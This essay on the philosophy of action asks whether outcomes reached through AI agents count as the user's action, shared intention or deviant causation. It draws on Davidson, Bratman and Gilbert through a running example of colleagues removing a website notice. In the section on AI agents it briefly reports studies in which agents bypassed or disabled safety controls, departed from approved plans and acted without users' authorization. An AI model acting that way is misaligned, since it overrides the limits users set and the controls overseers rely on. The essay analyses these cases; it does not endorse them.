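# Shared intention or deviant causation: how to read outcomes that people reach through AI agents

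## Intentions fulfilled through another agent

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. Their answers rely heavily on intention, which is present when someone waves and absent when someone's arm jerks. The distinction is harder to draw when another agent brings about the result a person intended. A manager wants a letter sent, and an assistant sends it. A gangster wants a rival dead, and a stranger happens to kill the rival first. Most people would credit the manager with getting the letter sent and call the gangster lucky, though both got what they intended.

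AI agents have made such cases routine. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own means and using tools. A person types a request, and the agent reaches the outcome through steps that the person neither took nor chose. One could say that the outcome only happens to fulfil the person's intention, that the agent acted at the person's request, or that the two of them did something together.

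### Caused in the right way

The usual starting point is the causal theory of action, which holds that behaviour is an intentional action when a fitting mental state, usually an intention, causes it in the right way. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* uses an example to show why the theory appeals to causes. Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut, and he would also like a bottle of cream soda, which he believes he can get there. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went only for the haircut, something must distinguish the desire that explains his going from the one he merely has. Davidson's answer was that the desire for a haircut caused him to go.

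Causation is not enough for intentional action, as Davidson's own example in *Freedom to Act* (1973) shows. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the result he wanted, but he never chose to let go. A climber who dropped the man on purpose could have had the same desire and belief and moved his hands the same way. The only difference would be how the desire and belief caused the movement. Philosophers call the unnerved climber's case a deviant causal chain, in which an intention (or, here, a belief and a desire) causes the intended result, but not in the way that would make the result an intentional action.

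The account therefore depends on the words "in the right way," which Davidson despaired of spelling out. Later causal theorists have been more hopeful, and many require the mental state to keep guiding the movement as it happens, or the movement to be sensitive to what the situation calls for. The climber's movement lacks this sensitivity because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his hands would not have opened any differently if the rope had been stickier.

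The climber's case is one of basic deviance because the causal chain goes wrong between his state of mind and the movement of his body. In non-basic deviance, the person acts just as intended, but the chain goes wrong between the action and its later result. Davidson borrowed an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein (2018) replaces the pigs with a person. Assassin A fires and misses, but the shot wakes Assassin B, whom a different agency has sent to kill the same victim, and B shoots the victim dead. A intended the death and acted on that intention, and if A had not fired, B would have slept on and the victim would have lived. Bernstein argues that the law should still treat A's shot only as an attempt.

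The outcome resembled A's plan, a death by gunshot, so something else was missing between A's shot and the death. One proposal, which Davidson credits to David Armstrong, is that the chain of events must roughly follow the agent's own practical reasoning. A reasoned that pulling the trigger would send a bullet into the body, but A's bullet never reached it. This proposal seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't specify how closely events must follow the plan. As Bernstein notes, nobody plans the exact second of a death. Someone who delegates a task plans even less, because they leave the middle steps to the other agent.

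### Through a second agent's hands

Assassin B is an intermediary, a second agent through whom the chain runs. In his book *Natural Agency* (1989), the philosopher John Bishop coined the word "heteromesial" for chains that run "from intention to matching behavior through the intentional actions of a second ...", in the definition that Buckareff (2025) quotes in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. Bishop was thinking of the first agent's own bodily behaviour, but the word can easily be extended to later results. It then covers Assassin B's case and every errand that one person runs for another.

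The best-known heteromesial chain comes from Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from the patient's brain and decides to stimulate the nerves so that the body moves exactly as the patient intends. Had the patient intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one, so the case passes the sensitivity test that the climber case fails. Yet the movement does not seem to be the patient's own action. Bishop compared this with a case in which an assistant merely holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. This chain also passes through someone else's intentional action, since the assistant holds the wires on purpose, but when the patient's arm goes up, raising it is surely the patient's own action.

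Bishop treats the two differently because of who has control. The neurophysiologist still decides how the body moves, even if his policy is to follow the patient's intentions. Bishop therefore set a condition on feedback, that if signals about the movement travel back to anyone's mind, they must travel back to the patient's.

The condition has not held up well. In *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, Aguilar has the neurophysiologist pass the signals on to the patient. Both brains then receive the feedback, so the condition can no longer explain why the movement is not the patient's doing. *Natural Agency, by John Bishop*, a review of the book, instead changes the wire-holder case so that he has to watch how the patient moves and adjust his grip accordingly. Feedback then goes to him as well as to the patient, or even instead of the patient, and the patient still seems to be acting.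 Peacocke proposed a stricter rule, that the causal chain to an intentional action may not pass through another person's intentions at all. Aguilar calls that rule arbitrary, and it would also imply that the patient with the wires does not act intentionally. The simpler idea behind Bishop's condition probably survives these objections. It matters who settles whether something happens, and the wire-holder settles very little once he has taken hold of the wires.

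Less of this applies to ordinary dealings between people than one might expect, because of a distinction that Aguilar draws in a footnote. He calls the neurophysiologist and the wire-holder "prosthetic" agents. In prosthetic cases, the second agent's action helps to produce the first agent's bodily movement, so the first agent has not completed an action until the second has done his part. In ordinary interaction, one person completes an action of their own, such as speaking or sending a letter, and that action prompts another person to act.

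Most outcomes that people reach through AI agents begin with a typed request. Typing it is a complete action, which the person finishes before the AI agent starts. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), the request is high-level and leaves much unsaid, so the AI agent interprets it, plans, chooses the steps and decides how to report on them. There are also prosthetic cases. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable brain-computer interface, built by UCLA engineers, in which an AI "co-pilot" helps to infer what the user intends and to move a cursor or a robotic arm accordingly. This is closer to Peacocke's neurophysiologist than to the man with the wires, because the co-pilot interprets signals as well as conducting them. But that is a special device, and when a person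 types a request, any deviance will be non-basic and should be compared with the case of the woken assassin.

In Buckareff's view, a causal chain can be deviant even if it runs through something that is not an agent. It would therefore not help to object that an AI system is not an agent in the philosopher's sense and that no chain through it could be heteromesial. He imagines a fail-safe device, implanted by a nefarious neurosurgeon, that carries out the first agent's intentions whenever they agree with the neurosurgeon's. He considers this chain deviant because the device, though not an agent, implements its designer's intentions by proxy.

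This claim is useful for AI agents, but only in a limited way. It means that a causal chain is not necessarily in order just because the intermediary has no intentions, but it does not show that a chain through an AI agent is deviant. Buckareff's device interrupts a process that would otherwise have been the person's own action, and a typed request involves no such interruption. The device's designer also has a view about the very intentions it executes, while the company that trained an AI agent usually does not know about the specific task.

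### Mara, Theo and the notice

Suppose Mara works for a small firm whose website carries a false notice that the deadline for orders has passed. She wants the notice gone by nine in the morning. She cannot edit the site, but her colleague Theo can. In each of four versions, Mara sends Theo a message, Theo does something at his keyboard, and the notice is gone by nine.

1. The evening before, they agreed how to do it. Theo would take down the notice and leave the rest of the site alone, and Mara would check the page from her phone. Her message says that she is ready, and he does what they agreed.
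2. The buzz of her message wakes Theo, who never reads it. He has been brooding over a quarrel with the owner, and now that he is awake he deletes the whole site. The notice goes with it.
3. Theo reads the message and wants the notice gone as much as she does. His own password has expired, so he logs in with one that belongs to a colleague who is on holiday. Mara would have told him not to.
4. Mara's message says that a certain key will start a backup. It is a trick, and the key removes the notice. Theo presses it.

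Version 2 has the same structure as Bernstein's case, but without the guns. Mara's message affected the outcome, since Theo would otherwise have slept past nine, but her plan did not involve his quarrel with the owner. She got what she wanted, but it would be odd to say that she took the notice down.

Version 4 has the opposite result, which may be surprising because it is the only version in which Mara behaves badly towards Theo. Events follow her plan exactly. Davidson held that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. For example, a man who flips a switch may turn on the light intentionally and alert a burglar without meaning to. Theo presses the key intentionally, but he does not intentionally remove the notice. Only Mara has that intention, and she uses Theo much as she might have used a timer. There is a good case that she removed the notice intentionally,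 but none that they removed it together.

Version 3 is difficult because we can't apply the plan-matching test until we decide how far an unspoken limit counts as part of a plan. If Mara planned only that Theo would deal with the matter, her plan succeeded. If her plan included an unspoken limit, that he would use means she could accept, it failed.

### An AI agent in Theo's place

Suppose Mara now sends the same message to an AI agent that has access to the firm's website. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services, so Mara is this agent's user. The agent's tools are whatever software lets it change the site.

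The first version still holds in principle after the swap. Mara reads a plan drawn up by the AI agent and approves it, and the agent carries it out. In practice, the last step is a common point of failure. Mittal and colleagues classified 6,623 failures from Reddit posts in which people described AI agents handling tasks in ways they did not expect. Departures from the expected course of the work, such as an approved plan, made up 11.5 percent of the failures, and breaches of explicit instructions made up another 13 percent. Because these are shares of complaints, they do not measure how often approved plans go astray, but they do show that this is a familiar complaint.

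Users have had experiences much like Version 3. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, calls this "delegation regret". The students generally rated the results as successful, with averages of at least 4.30 on four of the five tasks and 3.70 on the other, which involved email. But many were uneasy because the AI agent had acted without their authorization. Even students who had explicitly asked for an action expected to approve its final step separately. This is some evidence that people's plans contain unspoken limits, as Mara's may have. It does not settle whether a result reached by crossing such a limit is still something the user did, since people also regret what they have done themselves. Something like the borrowed password also happens in practice. Of 17 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues asked, five had encountered an AI agent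 that bypassed or disabled a safety or security control to continue a task.

The other two versions are harder to apply to AI agents because they depend on Theo's mental states. In version 2, he deletes the site for reasons of his own. Perhaps an AI agent can have reasons of its own. If not, the nearest equivalent is a case in which Mara's message starts an AI agent, which then follows someone else's leftover instruction to wipe the site. In version 4, Theo has a false belief about the key. Mara can give an AI agent a false description of a command, but whether this deceives the agent depends on whether it has beliefs.

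The AI cases can be read in four ways. On the first reading, the route is a deviant causal chain, and the notice's disappearance fulfils Mara's intention without being her intentional action. On the second, the removal is action on request. The AI agent removes the notice because Mara asked, and the two need not intend anything together. On the third, it is joint action, which two or more agents do together rather than side by side. Joint action is usually thought to rest on a shared intention, which is whatever makes it true that "we intend" to do something. Michael Bratman, roughly, builds shared intention out of each party's intention that the thing come about through the other's intention as well as their own. Margaret Gilbert builds it out of a joint commitment, which the parties create together and none can cancel alone. On the fourth reading, the removal is the AI agent's own act,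 which Mara at most set off.

These readings do not all exclude one another. When the human Theo deletes the site in a temper, the deletion is his own act, and the chain from Mara's intention to the missing notice is also deviant. With an AI agent in his place, calling the deletion the intermediary's own act presupposes that the AI agent can act intentionally. If it cannot, the site may be gone without anyone having intentionally deleted it. The request reading and the joint reading conflict more sharply in version 1, where everything goes to plan and both fit what an onlooker would see. Choosing between them depends on what Mara and her intermediary each intended about the other's part.

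## Bratman: acting by way of each other's intentions

Since the early 1990s, the philosopher Michael Bratman has been working out what people who act together intend about each other. One of his examples extends a favourite of Gilbert's. Two friends are walking down Fifth Avenue together, and a stranger happens to be walking beside them. The three don't bump into each other, and each can see what the others are doing and does what seems best given how they are moving. Yet only the friends are walking together. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) asks what makes the difference.

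Bratman answers that the friends share an intention to walk together, though he admits that this explains little until we know what a shared intention is. He asks what intentions do for one person and then looks for something that does the same for two.

For Bratman, intentions are parts of plans. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, imagines planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan requires him to work out how to get there and rules out some options, such as buying a ticket to Paris instead. He can decide on the route from the airport later, but he shouldn't reconsider whether to go without new information. Desires and beliefs put no such pressure on a person. People often want two things they know they can't both have, and someone who expects to offend somebody at a party doesn't have to work out how to do it.

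A shared intention should likewise help people coordinate their actions and plans, and give them a framework for bargaining when they disagree about means. Bratman tries to explain this using individuals' ordinary intentions, provided that those intentions are about the right things and connect in the right way. He therefore needs neither a group mind nor the special kind of "we-intention" that the philosopher John Searle thought unavoidable. He limits his account to "modest sociality", meaning small-scale joint action in which nobody has authority over anybody else. This includes two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Mara and Theo fit well enough, since they are colleagues. A user who instructs an AI agent is an awkward case because the user has authority over the agent.

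### Six conditions

Bratman developed the account over two decades. "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992) begins with three features of such activity, which Hoffman (2003) lists in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*: the parties respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. "Shared Intention" (1993) requires each party to intend the joint activity, and to intend that it come about because of both their intentions and through subplans that mesh. All this must be common knowledge between them. The lecture notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* trace his additions from 1997 onwards, chiefly that each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's does.

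In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig sets out the version Bratman reached in his book *Shared Agency* (2014). Slightly simplified, with "J" standing for any joint activity, it is as follows.

1. Intention: each of us intends that we J.
2. Interlock and mesh: each of us intends that we J by way of both our intentions that we J, with each responding to the other along the way, and so by way of subplans that mesh.
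3. Belief: each of us believes that we will J in this way if both intentions persist, and that each intention depends on the other for its persistence.
4. Interdependence: the two intentions really do depend on each other in this way.
5. Common knowledge: all of this is common knowledge between us.
6. Responsiveness: our shared intention leads to our J-ing because each of us openly responds to the other's intentions and actions in ways that keep us on course for J.

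Two people who meet the first five conditions share an intention. If they also meet the sixth, they act on it together.

The intention condition looks circular. If "we J" already means that we do something together on purpose, Bratman has put the thing he wants to explain inside the explanation. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, attributes a related worry to Christopher Kutz and Björn Petersson. Bratman replies that many joint activities have a neutral description. There is a sense of "walking together" in which the friends are walking together with the stranger too, and he puts only this thin sense into each person's intention. The other conditions are supposed to supply the rest. The word "we" can likewise mean only "those of us in this part of the park". For activities with no obvious neutral description, such as having a conversation, Bratman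 suggests that people first gain the idea of acting together from simpler cases and then use it in more complex intentions. The reply seems good enough for taking down a notice, since two people could between them cause a notice to disappear without cooperating.

Subplans are each person's more detailed plans for reaching the goal, and they mesh when it is possible to carry all of them out. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* repeats, two people intend that they paint the house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over, so their subplans do not mesh. Bratman requires each of them to intend that the subplans mesh, which gives each a reason to try to resolve the conflict when they discover it. He doesn't require the subplans to mesh from the start, because then the two would have nothing to discuss. Their motives for painting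 can still differ. In the encyclopedia's example, rival political parties pass a law together, each for reasons that the other finds unacceptable.

Bratman also derives a disposition to help from these intentions. If your companion intends that the two of you travel together by way of your intention as well as his, then your playing your part is among his ends. A person who has an end is under rational pressure to take the means to it. So if you are struggling with your luggage and he can easily help, his own plan gives him a reason to do so.

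The interdependence condition can hold, for example, because the trip would be no fun alone, because neither traveller could board the plane without the other's help, or because they have exchanged promises. Bratman treats promises as only one possible source because he thinks people can share an intention without owing each other anything, which Gilbert denies. Bratman imagines two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who advocated self-interest, who sing a duet after each has announced that there are "no obligations". He also requires only that each intention depend on the other to persist. If neither person could form the intention until the other had, it would be hard to see how they ever began.

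All this is a lot to attribute to two people carrying a sofa, but Bratman answers that most of it can be implicit. They may consciously think only "we're doing this", while their dispositions reveal the rest. For example, someone who reacts with "oh darn it!" on noticing that they have just got in the other person's way shows some sign of having intended to fit in with the other's plans.

He has also weakened his claim about the conditions as a set. In 1992 he offered them as necessary and sufficient for shared cooperative activity. By 1997 he claimed only that they were sufficient, because shared intention might take more than one form. Two people who don't meet one of the conditions might therefore still share an intention of some other form. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, goes further and argues that different theories are correct for different cases, even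 among groups of two or three.

Ludwig asks whether Bratman needs so many conditions. Suppose that people with a great deal at stake have the intentions described in conditions 1 and 2, but each doubts that they will succeed and that the others will stick with it. If they succeed in the way they intended, they have surely done it together, even though the belief condition fails, and with it the common knowledge condition. Ludwig concludes that the first two conditions probably constitute the shared intention by themselves. He says that adding the others does no harm, but neither would requiring everyone to wear an orange hat. He grants, however, that the other conditions help keep the arrangement stable, which hats would not.

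### The car boot

Bratman includes the interlocking part of condition 2 to rule out cases like the following. Two people each intend that they travel to Boston together, and each plans to achieve this by throwing the other into the boot of a car. Both meet the intention condition, because "travel together" has only its neutral sense and a journey with one of them in the boot would count. In an earlier version of the example, each plans to take the other for a walk by twisting his arm, and Bratman notes that each could say "we are going for a walk" in what he calls the mafia sense. We would not say that the two people share an intention in either version, because the other's intention to go plays no part in each person's plan.

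Bratman excludes the boot case for a reason to do with planning, not because kidnapping is wrong. A traveller who intends the trip to come about partly through his companion's intention has a reason to keep that intention effective, for instance by sharing information or carrying a bag. A kidnapper has no such reason, because he doesn't need his victim to want to see Boston, and the victim's own plans for getting there would get in his way. Two people who each intended to kidnap the other would therefore produce none of the coordination that a shared intention is supposed to produce.

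This does not rule out coercion. Bratman thinks it plausible that people can share an intention even when one has coerced the other into taking part. A threat works by giving its victim a reason to form the intention, whereas throwing the victim into the boot of a car makes the victim's intention unnecessary. Roth thinks that coercion leaves an activity less than fully shared. On either view, pressuring someone's will is different from bypassing it.

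A person can also use someone else's will without intending to. Bratman imagines that the stranger on Fifth Avenue would like to push you along but isn't strong enough. The stranger expects you to walk because you intend to, and he plans around that. He does not intend your intention to be effective, and he would happily do without it if he could. His intention therefore does not interlock with yours, even though his actions fit yours.

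When one person deceives another, their intentions can interlock even though their subplans don't mesh. Suppose you intend that the two of you go to New York by car. Your companion intends that you both go partly because of your intention to go, but he means to trick you into taking the train. He wants your will to play a part in where you go, but he overrides it on how you get there. Bratman says this fails condition 2 because your companion doesn't intend the trip to proceed through subplans that can both succeed.

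Ludwig shows that people can have partly meshing subplans without sharing an intention. In his example, two gangsters from rival families in Miami each have orders to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each knows that the other plans to lure him to a deserted lot, and each is confident of winning the fight there. Each therefore intends that they go to New York partly by way of the other's intention, and their subplans mesh until they reach the lot. But they don't share an intention to go to New York. Requiring subplans to mesh in every respect would be too strict, however. A brother who quietly spoils some of his sister's contributions to a project so that she won't outshine him, but never enough to endanger the project, is still doing it with her. Ludwig doesn't claim to know exactly how much mesh is required, but he suggests that the parties must intend to agree, within some margin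 of error, about what each of them is doing when they act.

### What happens to the chain through a second agent

Bratman's account changes how we see Bishop's heteromesial chains, though he was not writing about them. The change starts with what the first agent intends.

Suppose Mara intends only that the notice be gone by nine. Theo's decision to remove it is then a step between her intention and the result, but her intention doesn't specify whether the result should come about through his decision. Her plan therefore gives us very little to compare events with when we ask whether they followed it.

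Now suppose that Mara intends what Bratman describes, namely that she and Theo get the notice taken down by way of his intention as well as hers. Theo's decision is then part of what she intends. If he decides to remove the notice and does so because of that decision, the part of the causal chain that passes through him follows her plan. A route that bypassed him would depart from it. If the server crashed and the notice vanished, Mara would have the result she wanted, but she and Theo would not have done what they intended.

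A route through Theo's intention could still be the wrong one, as the trick with the train shows. The rest of condition 2 therefore requires Mara and Theo each to intend that the notice come down through subplans that they can both carry out, with each of them adjusting to the other. Condition 6 requires that the notice actually come down by such a route. Ludwig describes this condition as stating what it takes to satisfy the shared intention.

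Bratman's responsiveness condition resembles the sensitivity that many causal theorists require of a single person's movements, but it applies between people. The unnerved climber's movements lacked that sensitivity. If Theo finds that the notice appears on two pages, he should treat this as a problem for what they are doing and perhaps tell Mara. If Mara writes that the owner wants the notice kept until ten, Theo should wait. The adjustments also have to serve the joint goal. Two soldiers trying to kill each other respond closely to each other's movements, but not in support of anything they both intend.

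It is open to argument how much actual adjustment the condition should require. Ludwig describes saboteurs who have agreed not to contact one another, to reduce the risk of discovery, and who each carry out their part of the mission alone. They act together without responding to one another once the mission has begun. Much delegated work is like this, and so is Theo's half hour alone at his keyboard. Bratman now claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so he can accept the saboteurs' mission as another form of joint action. But then we can't conclude that two people are acting separately just because they don't communicate while they work.

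The new verdict on the chain also has limits. Bratman's conditions make removing the notice something that Mara and Theo did, but they don't make Theo's keystrokes Mara's actions. Bratman can therefore stay out of the dispute over Peacocke's rule against chains that pass through another person's intentions. He also assumes that each party's own behaviour follows from that party's own intentions in the right way. If Theo became so nervous about removing the notice that his finger slipped onto the key, condition 6 would not explain what had gone wrong. This leaves open whether condition 6 rules out every deviant route between two people.

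### Mara and Theo, condition by condition

Version 1, in which they agree on the plan the evening before, meets all six conditions if we fill in the story in any natural way. Each intends that they get the notice taken down, with Theo editing the site and Mara checking the page. Each intends this to happen through the other's intention, and the agreement shows that they want their subplans to mesh. Mara can't edit the site, so she could not go on intending that they do it if Theo dropped out. Theo would have no reason to continue if Mara told him that the notice should stay. They have discussed all this, so it is common knowledge. In the morning he waits for her message before he starts, and she looks at the page when he has finished, which is all the responsiveness the task needs.

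Version 2, in which the buzz of the message wakes Theo and he deletes the site in a temper, fails the intention condition. Theo lacks the basic intention that he and Mara take down the notice, so Mara's intention has nothing to interlock with. He intends to destroy the owner's website, and he may not be thinking about the notice at all.

A small change shows what the responsiveness condition adds. Suppose Mara and Theo made the agreement of version 1, and Theo still means to keep it later that morning. Mara's message saying she is ready wakes him, and before reading it he remembers the quarrel and deletes everything. This time they did share an intention, and it helped cause the result, because Mara sent the message to carry it out. But Theo was not responding to what the message said, and an advertisement would have woken him just as well. Condition 6 fails, which is enough to make the notice's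 disappearance match their shared intention only by luck.

Version 4, in which Mara tricks Theo into pressing the key, also fails the intention condition on Theo's side, since he thinks he is starting a backup. There is also a failure on Mara's side, because she relies only on Theo's intention to press a key and has arranged matters so that he needn't intend to remove the notice. Her trick is therefore closer to the car boot case than to the train case, where the deceived traveller at least intends to reach New York. Theo does not intend any part of what Mara is using him for. Common knowledge must also fail, because the plan works only while Theo doesn't know about it.

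Version 3, with the borrowed password, is again the difficult case, but Bratman's conditions make the difficulty easier to identify. Suppose Mara and Theo both intend that they get the notice taken down, each partly through the other's intention. Any problem must then lie in how their subplans mesh, and our verdict depends on what Theo had in mind when he used a colleague's login.

If he guessed that Mara would object and kept quiet for that reason, he intended to get around her subplans, much as the man with the train tickets did, rather than to have their subplans mesh. Condition 2 therefore fails, and they had no shared intention of Bratman's kind, even though they are both glad that the notice has gone.

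If it never occurred to Theo that Mara might mind, he may well have intended their subplans to mesh and failed to achieve it. In that case they did share an intention, but what happened did not satisfy it, because the notice didn't come down through subplans that both could carry out. The failure lies in condition 6, since he did not adjust to a limit that mattered to her. This assumes that Mara's plan already contained the limit. Bratman insists that plans are normally partial, and she may never have thought about passwords. If so, her plan left the question open, and Theo settled it for both of them without asking. That is less serious than contradicting her plan, but it is still a failure of responsiveness.

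Ludwig would probably add that small failures of mesh do not matter. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half the house each, but they misunderstand each other and Jake starts some way round from where Sue expects. The house still gets painted. Ludwig thinks that they painted it together intentionally, and that such slips can happen anywhere. It would be absurd to say that they were merely lucky. But in these cases, he says, people complete the task in the spirit in which they undertook it. Sue has no reason to care where Jake started, whereas Mara would have told Theo to stop. If we allow for some error, how much we allow should depend on what the parties would have objected to, and that rules out the borrowed password.

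Bratman's conditions are only sufficient, so failing to meet one doesn't prove that there was no joint action. The case against joint action is stronger in versions 2 and 4 than in version 3. In versions 2 and 4, Theo has no intention to do what Mara wants done, and it is hard to imagine a plausible form of shared intention that doesn't require one. In version 3, he has that intention but violates a limit on how to carry it out. A less demanding theory could reasonably say that he and Mara took the notice down together and that he did his part badly.

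### Intending what someone else will decide

Everything so far assumes that Mara can intend that she and Theo get the notice taken down. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, doubted that anyone could share an intention in this way.

His argument depends on the difference between intending something and merely aiming at it. A scholar can apply for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she can't take both, and let the institutions decide. She is aiming at each, but she can't plan on having both, and she probably can't plan on either, because neither is up to her. To intend something in the stricter sense is to settle a question, and people can settle only what is up to them.

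Suppose two people are about to lift a sofa. Each can decide whether to lift one end, but whether the sofa leaves the floor depends on both. If one of them decides that "we" will lift it, that person is treating the other's part as settled, and if it is still open, the person hasn't decided what "we" will do. Velleman allows that a boss can intend what "we" will do, since the employee will do as the boss says, but then the boss has made the decision alone. Two equals would need, in his words, "more discretion than there is to go around" for each to intend the whole activity.

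In "I Intend that We J" (1997), Bratman replied that people regularly intend things that depend on matters outside their control, as long as they can predict how those matters will turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reply with someone who intends to work on a tan at the beach this afternoon. The sunbather doesn't control the weather, but a reliable forecast of sunshine makes the intention reasonable. Similarly, Mara can intend that she and Theo take down the notice if she has good reason to predict that he will do his part.

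Bratman's full reply involves more than a forecast of what Theo will do. Theo's intention depends partly on Mara's, whereas the sun will shine whether or not anyone goes to the beach. Because of the interdependence condition, she can be confident that he will go on intending the joint activity if she does, and that the notice will come down if they both do. By keeping her intention, she therefore helps settle the matter, partly by supporting his, and he does the same for her. Two intentions that depend on each other can settle a question together, and both people keep control of their own decisions. The lecture notes *Two (Failed?) Objections to Bratman* locate the mistake in the assumption that if one person's intention settles a question, the other's can't.

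Before his article appeared, Velleman added a footnote saying that Bratman had refuted the objection. He left the objection in because Bratman had quoted it. He maintained only that the problem of shared discretion comes up again inside intentions about what "we" will do, in a form that Bratman had shown how to solve.

Roth finds prediction inadequate, at least in its simple form. He describes someone who wants a friend to join a political demonstration but knows the friend will never get around to it. This person suggests lunch near the route and a film two hours later, correctly predicting that they will come across the march with time to spare and that the friend will join in. The planner intended all along that they would both attend, but it seems wrong to say that they went to the protest together, at least to begin with, because the planner treated the friend as something to predict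 and arrange.

Bratman's other conditions handle that case reasonably well, since the friend knew nothing of the plan and there was no common knowledge. Roth's main argument is harder to answer. If Mara relies on a prediction of Theo's intention, she has to think that his intention will be effective. It will be effective only if she intends to do her part. So to judge whether she can rely on him, she must predict that she will have the intention she is still deciding whether to form. Once she has predicted that, she seems to have nothing left to decide.

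Roth says that Bratman's own version is subtler than this and evades the criticism. Bratman's 2022 formulation shows why. It requires a participant to be confident that if she continues to intend that they act, they will. Mara can believe this about herself and Theo before she has any view about what she will decide, just as someone can know that the lift will come if he presses the button without predicting that he will press it. She can therefore use the conditional belief in making her decision, which is still hers to make.

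Velleman's own solution was to make the intentions conditional, so that each person intends to act provided that the other does too. Roth objects that two people who each say "I will if you will" have not yet committed themselves to anything. Bratman's parties are in a better position because each simply intends that the two of them act, and only how long that intention lasts depends on the other person.

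Bishop objects that Peacocke's neurophysiologist, not the patient, decides how the arm moves. Velleman started from a very similar thought, that the outcome is up to another person, and concluded that one cannot even intend that outcome.

The reply to Velleman does not answer Bishop. Suppose the patient knows all about the neurophysiologist and can predict with complete confidence that his arm will go up whenever he intends it to. He can then reasonably intend that it go up. But it doesn't follow that he raises it himself, because predicting someone else's action, however well, doesn't make it his own.

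On Bratman's account, two people can do something together without either of them having settled the result alone. If one of them had, that would suggest they hadn't acted together. That the result was up to the second agent counts against joint action only if it was not also up to the first, or if only one agent's intention depended on the other's. The neurophysiologist's case has this one-way dependence. He adjusts to the patient's intentions, but the patient would still intend to raise the arm even if the neurophysiologist lost interest. In the first version of Mara's story, Theo could refuse and Mara could call it off, and each would treat the other's change of mind as a reason to stop.

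## Gilbert: joint commitment

On Bratman's account, a shared intention lasts only as long as each person keeps their own part of it. If Theo changes his mind overnight, he and Mara no longer share an intention to take down the notice, and whether he has let her down is a separate, moral question. Margaret Gilbert thinks the two questions are harder to separate. In her view, people who do something together owe it to each other to play their parts, and this obligation comes from the nature of acting together.

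### A walk on Horsebarn Road

Gilbert (1990) builds up to this view with a story in *Walking Together*. Sue Jones is out for a walk when a man in a black cloak starts walking about a foot away from her. They are obviously not going for a walk together. Gilbert then supposes that Sue recognises him as Jack Smith, whom she would like to get to know, and that he feels the same about her. Both now want to keep walking side by side, but each may suspect that the other would rather be alone. So Gilbert makes their wishes common knowledge, and even has each tell the other the goal.

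Gilbert thinks something is still missing, which becomes clear if Jack draws ahead. If he and Sue were going for a walk together, Sue could tell him with some impatience to slow down, and both would understand that she was entitled to. She has no such entitlement if they only have the same goal and know it. She can predict that Jack will slow down to get what he wants, and think him foolish if he doesn't, but he hasn't failed her. Jack might believe he has a moral duty to make people happy, and so to wait for her, but people can go for a walk together without believing this.

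A short conversation is enough to supply what is missing. Jack asks Sue whether he may join her, and she says that she would like some company. Each has now openly expressed readiness to take on the goal jointly. Gilbert calls the result a "pool of wills" dedicated to a single goal, and Velleman developed this phrase into his own account of how two people can literally share one intention. Gilbert distinguishes joint commitment from an exchange of promises, in which each person takes on a separate obligation. Jack and Sue become committed at the same moment, and neither is committed unless both are.

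### Committed as a body

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, defines shared intention in terms of joint commitment. On her definition, to share an intention is to be "jointly committed to intend as a body" to do something.

In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) introduces the idea through ordinary decisions. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the cafe on a whim, because she decided to go there and hasn't changed her mind. Her decision committed her to going, and she could release herself by changing her mind. A joint commitment binds people in much the same way, except that they must all take part in making or ending it.

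To make a joint commitment, each person must openly express readiness to be committed together, and these expressions must be common knowledge. "Shall we dance?" and "Yes! Let's" are enough. Words aren't always necessary. In one of Gilbert's examples, a third person tells two people to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details.

The phrase "as a body" means that the parties must, as far as possible, act as a single person with that intention would. In her 2021 lecture *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert imagines that our goal is to give a spare room one coat of paint. If you have just painted a wall, I shouldn't paint it again. This resembles Bratman's requirement that subplans mesh. But Bratman requires each person to intend that the subplans mesh, whereas for Gilbert the two are jointly committed to making them mesh, whatever either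 intends.

Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed a "plural subject", by which she means only those people standing in that relation. The term sounds like a group mind, and Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, points out that Gilbert once wrote of a "supra-individual unit". Gilbert has since made clear that joint commitment creates no new centre of consciousness.

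### Three tests

Gilbert proposes three tests for a theory of shared intention, and she argues that theories built out of personal intentions can't pass them all.

Gilbert's disjunction criterion is that people can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to carry it out. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises that the climb will be too much for him and decides to stop halfway, but puts off telling Olive, who has secretly made the same decision. When Pam meets them and asks how far they intend to go, Olive answers that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks this answer is true. She also argues from a point that Bratman accepts, that people can make an agreement without intending to keep it. She says that two people who have just agreed to go to the library can already say "we intend to go", whatever each privately intends.

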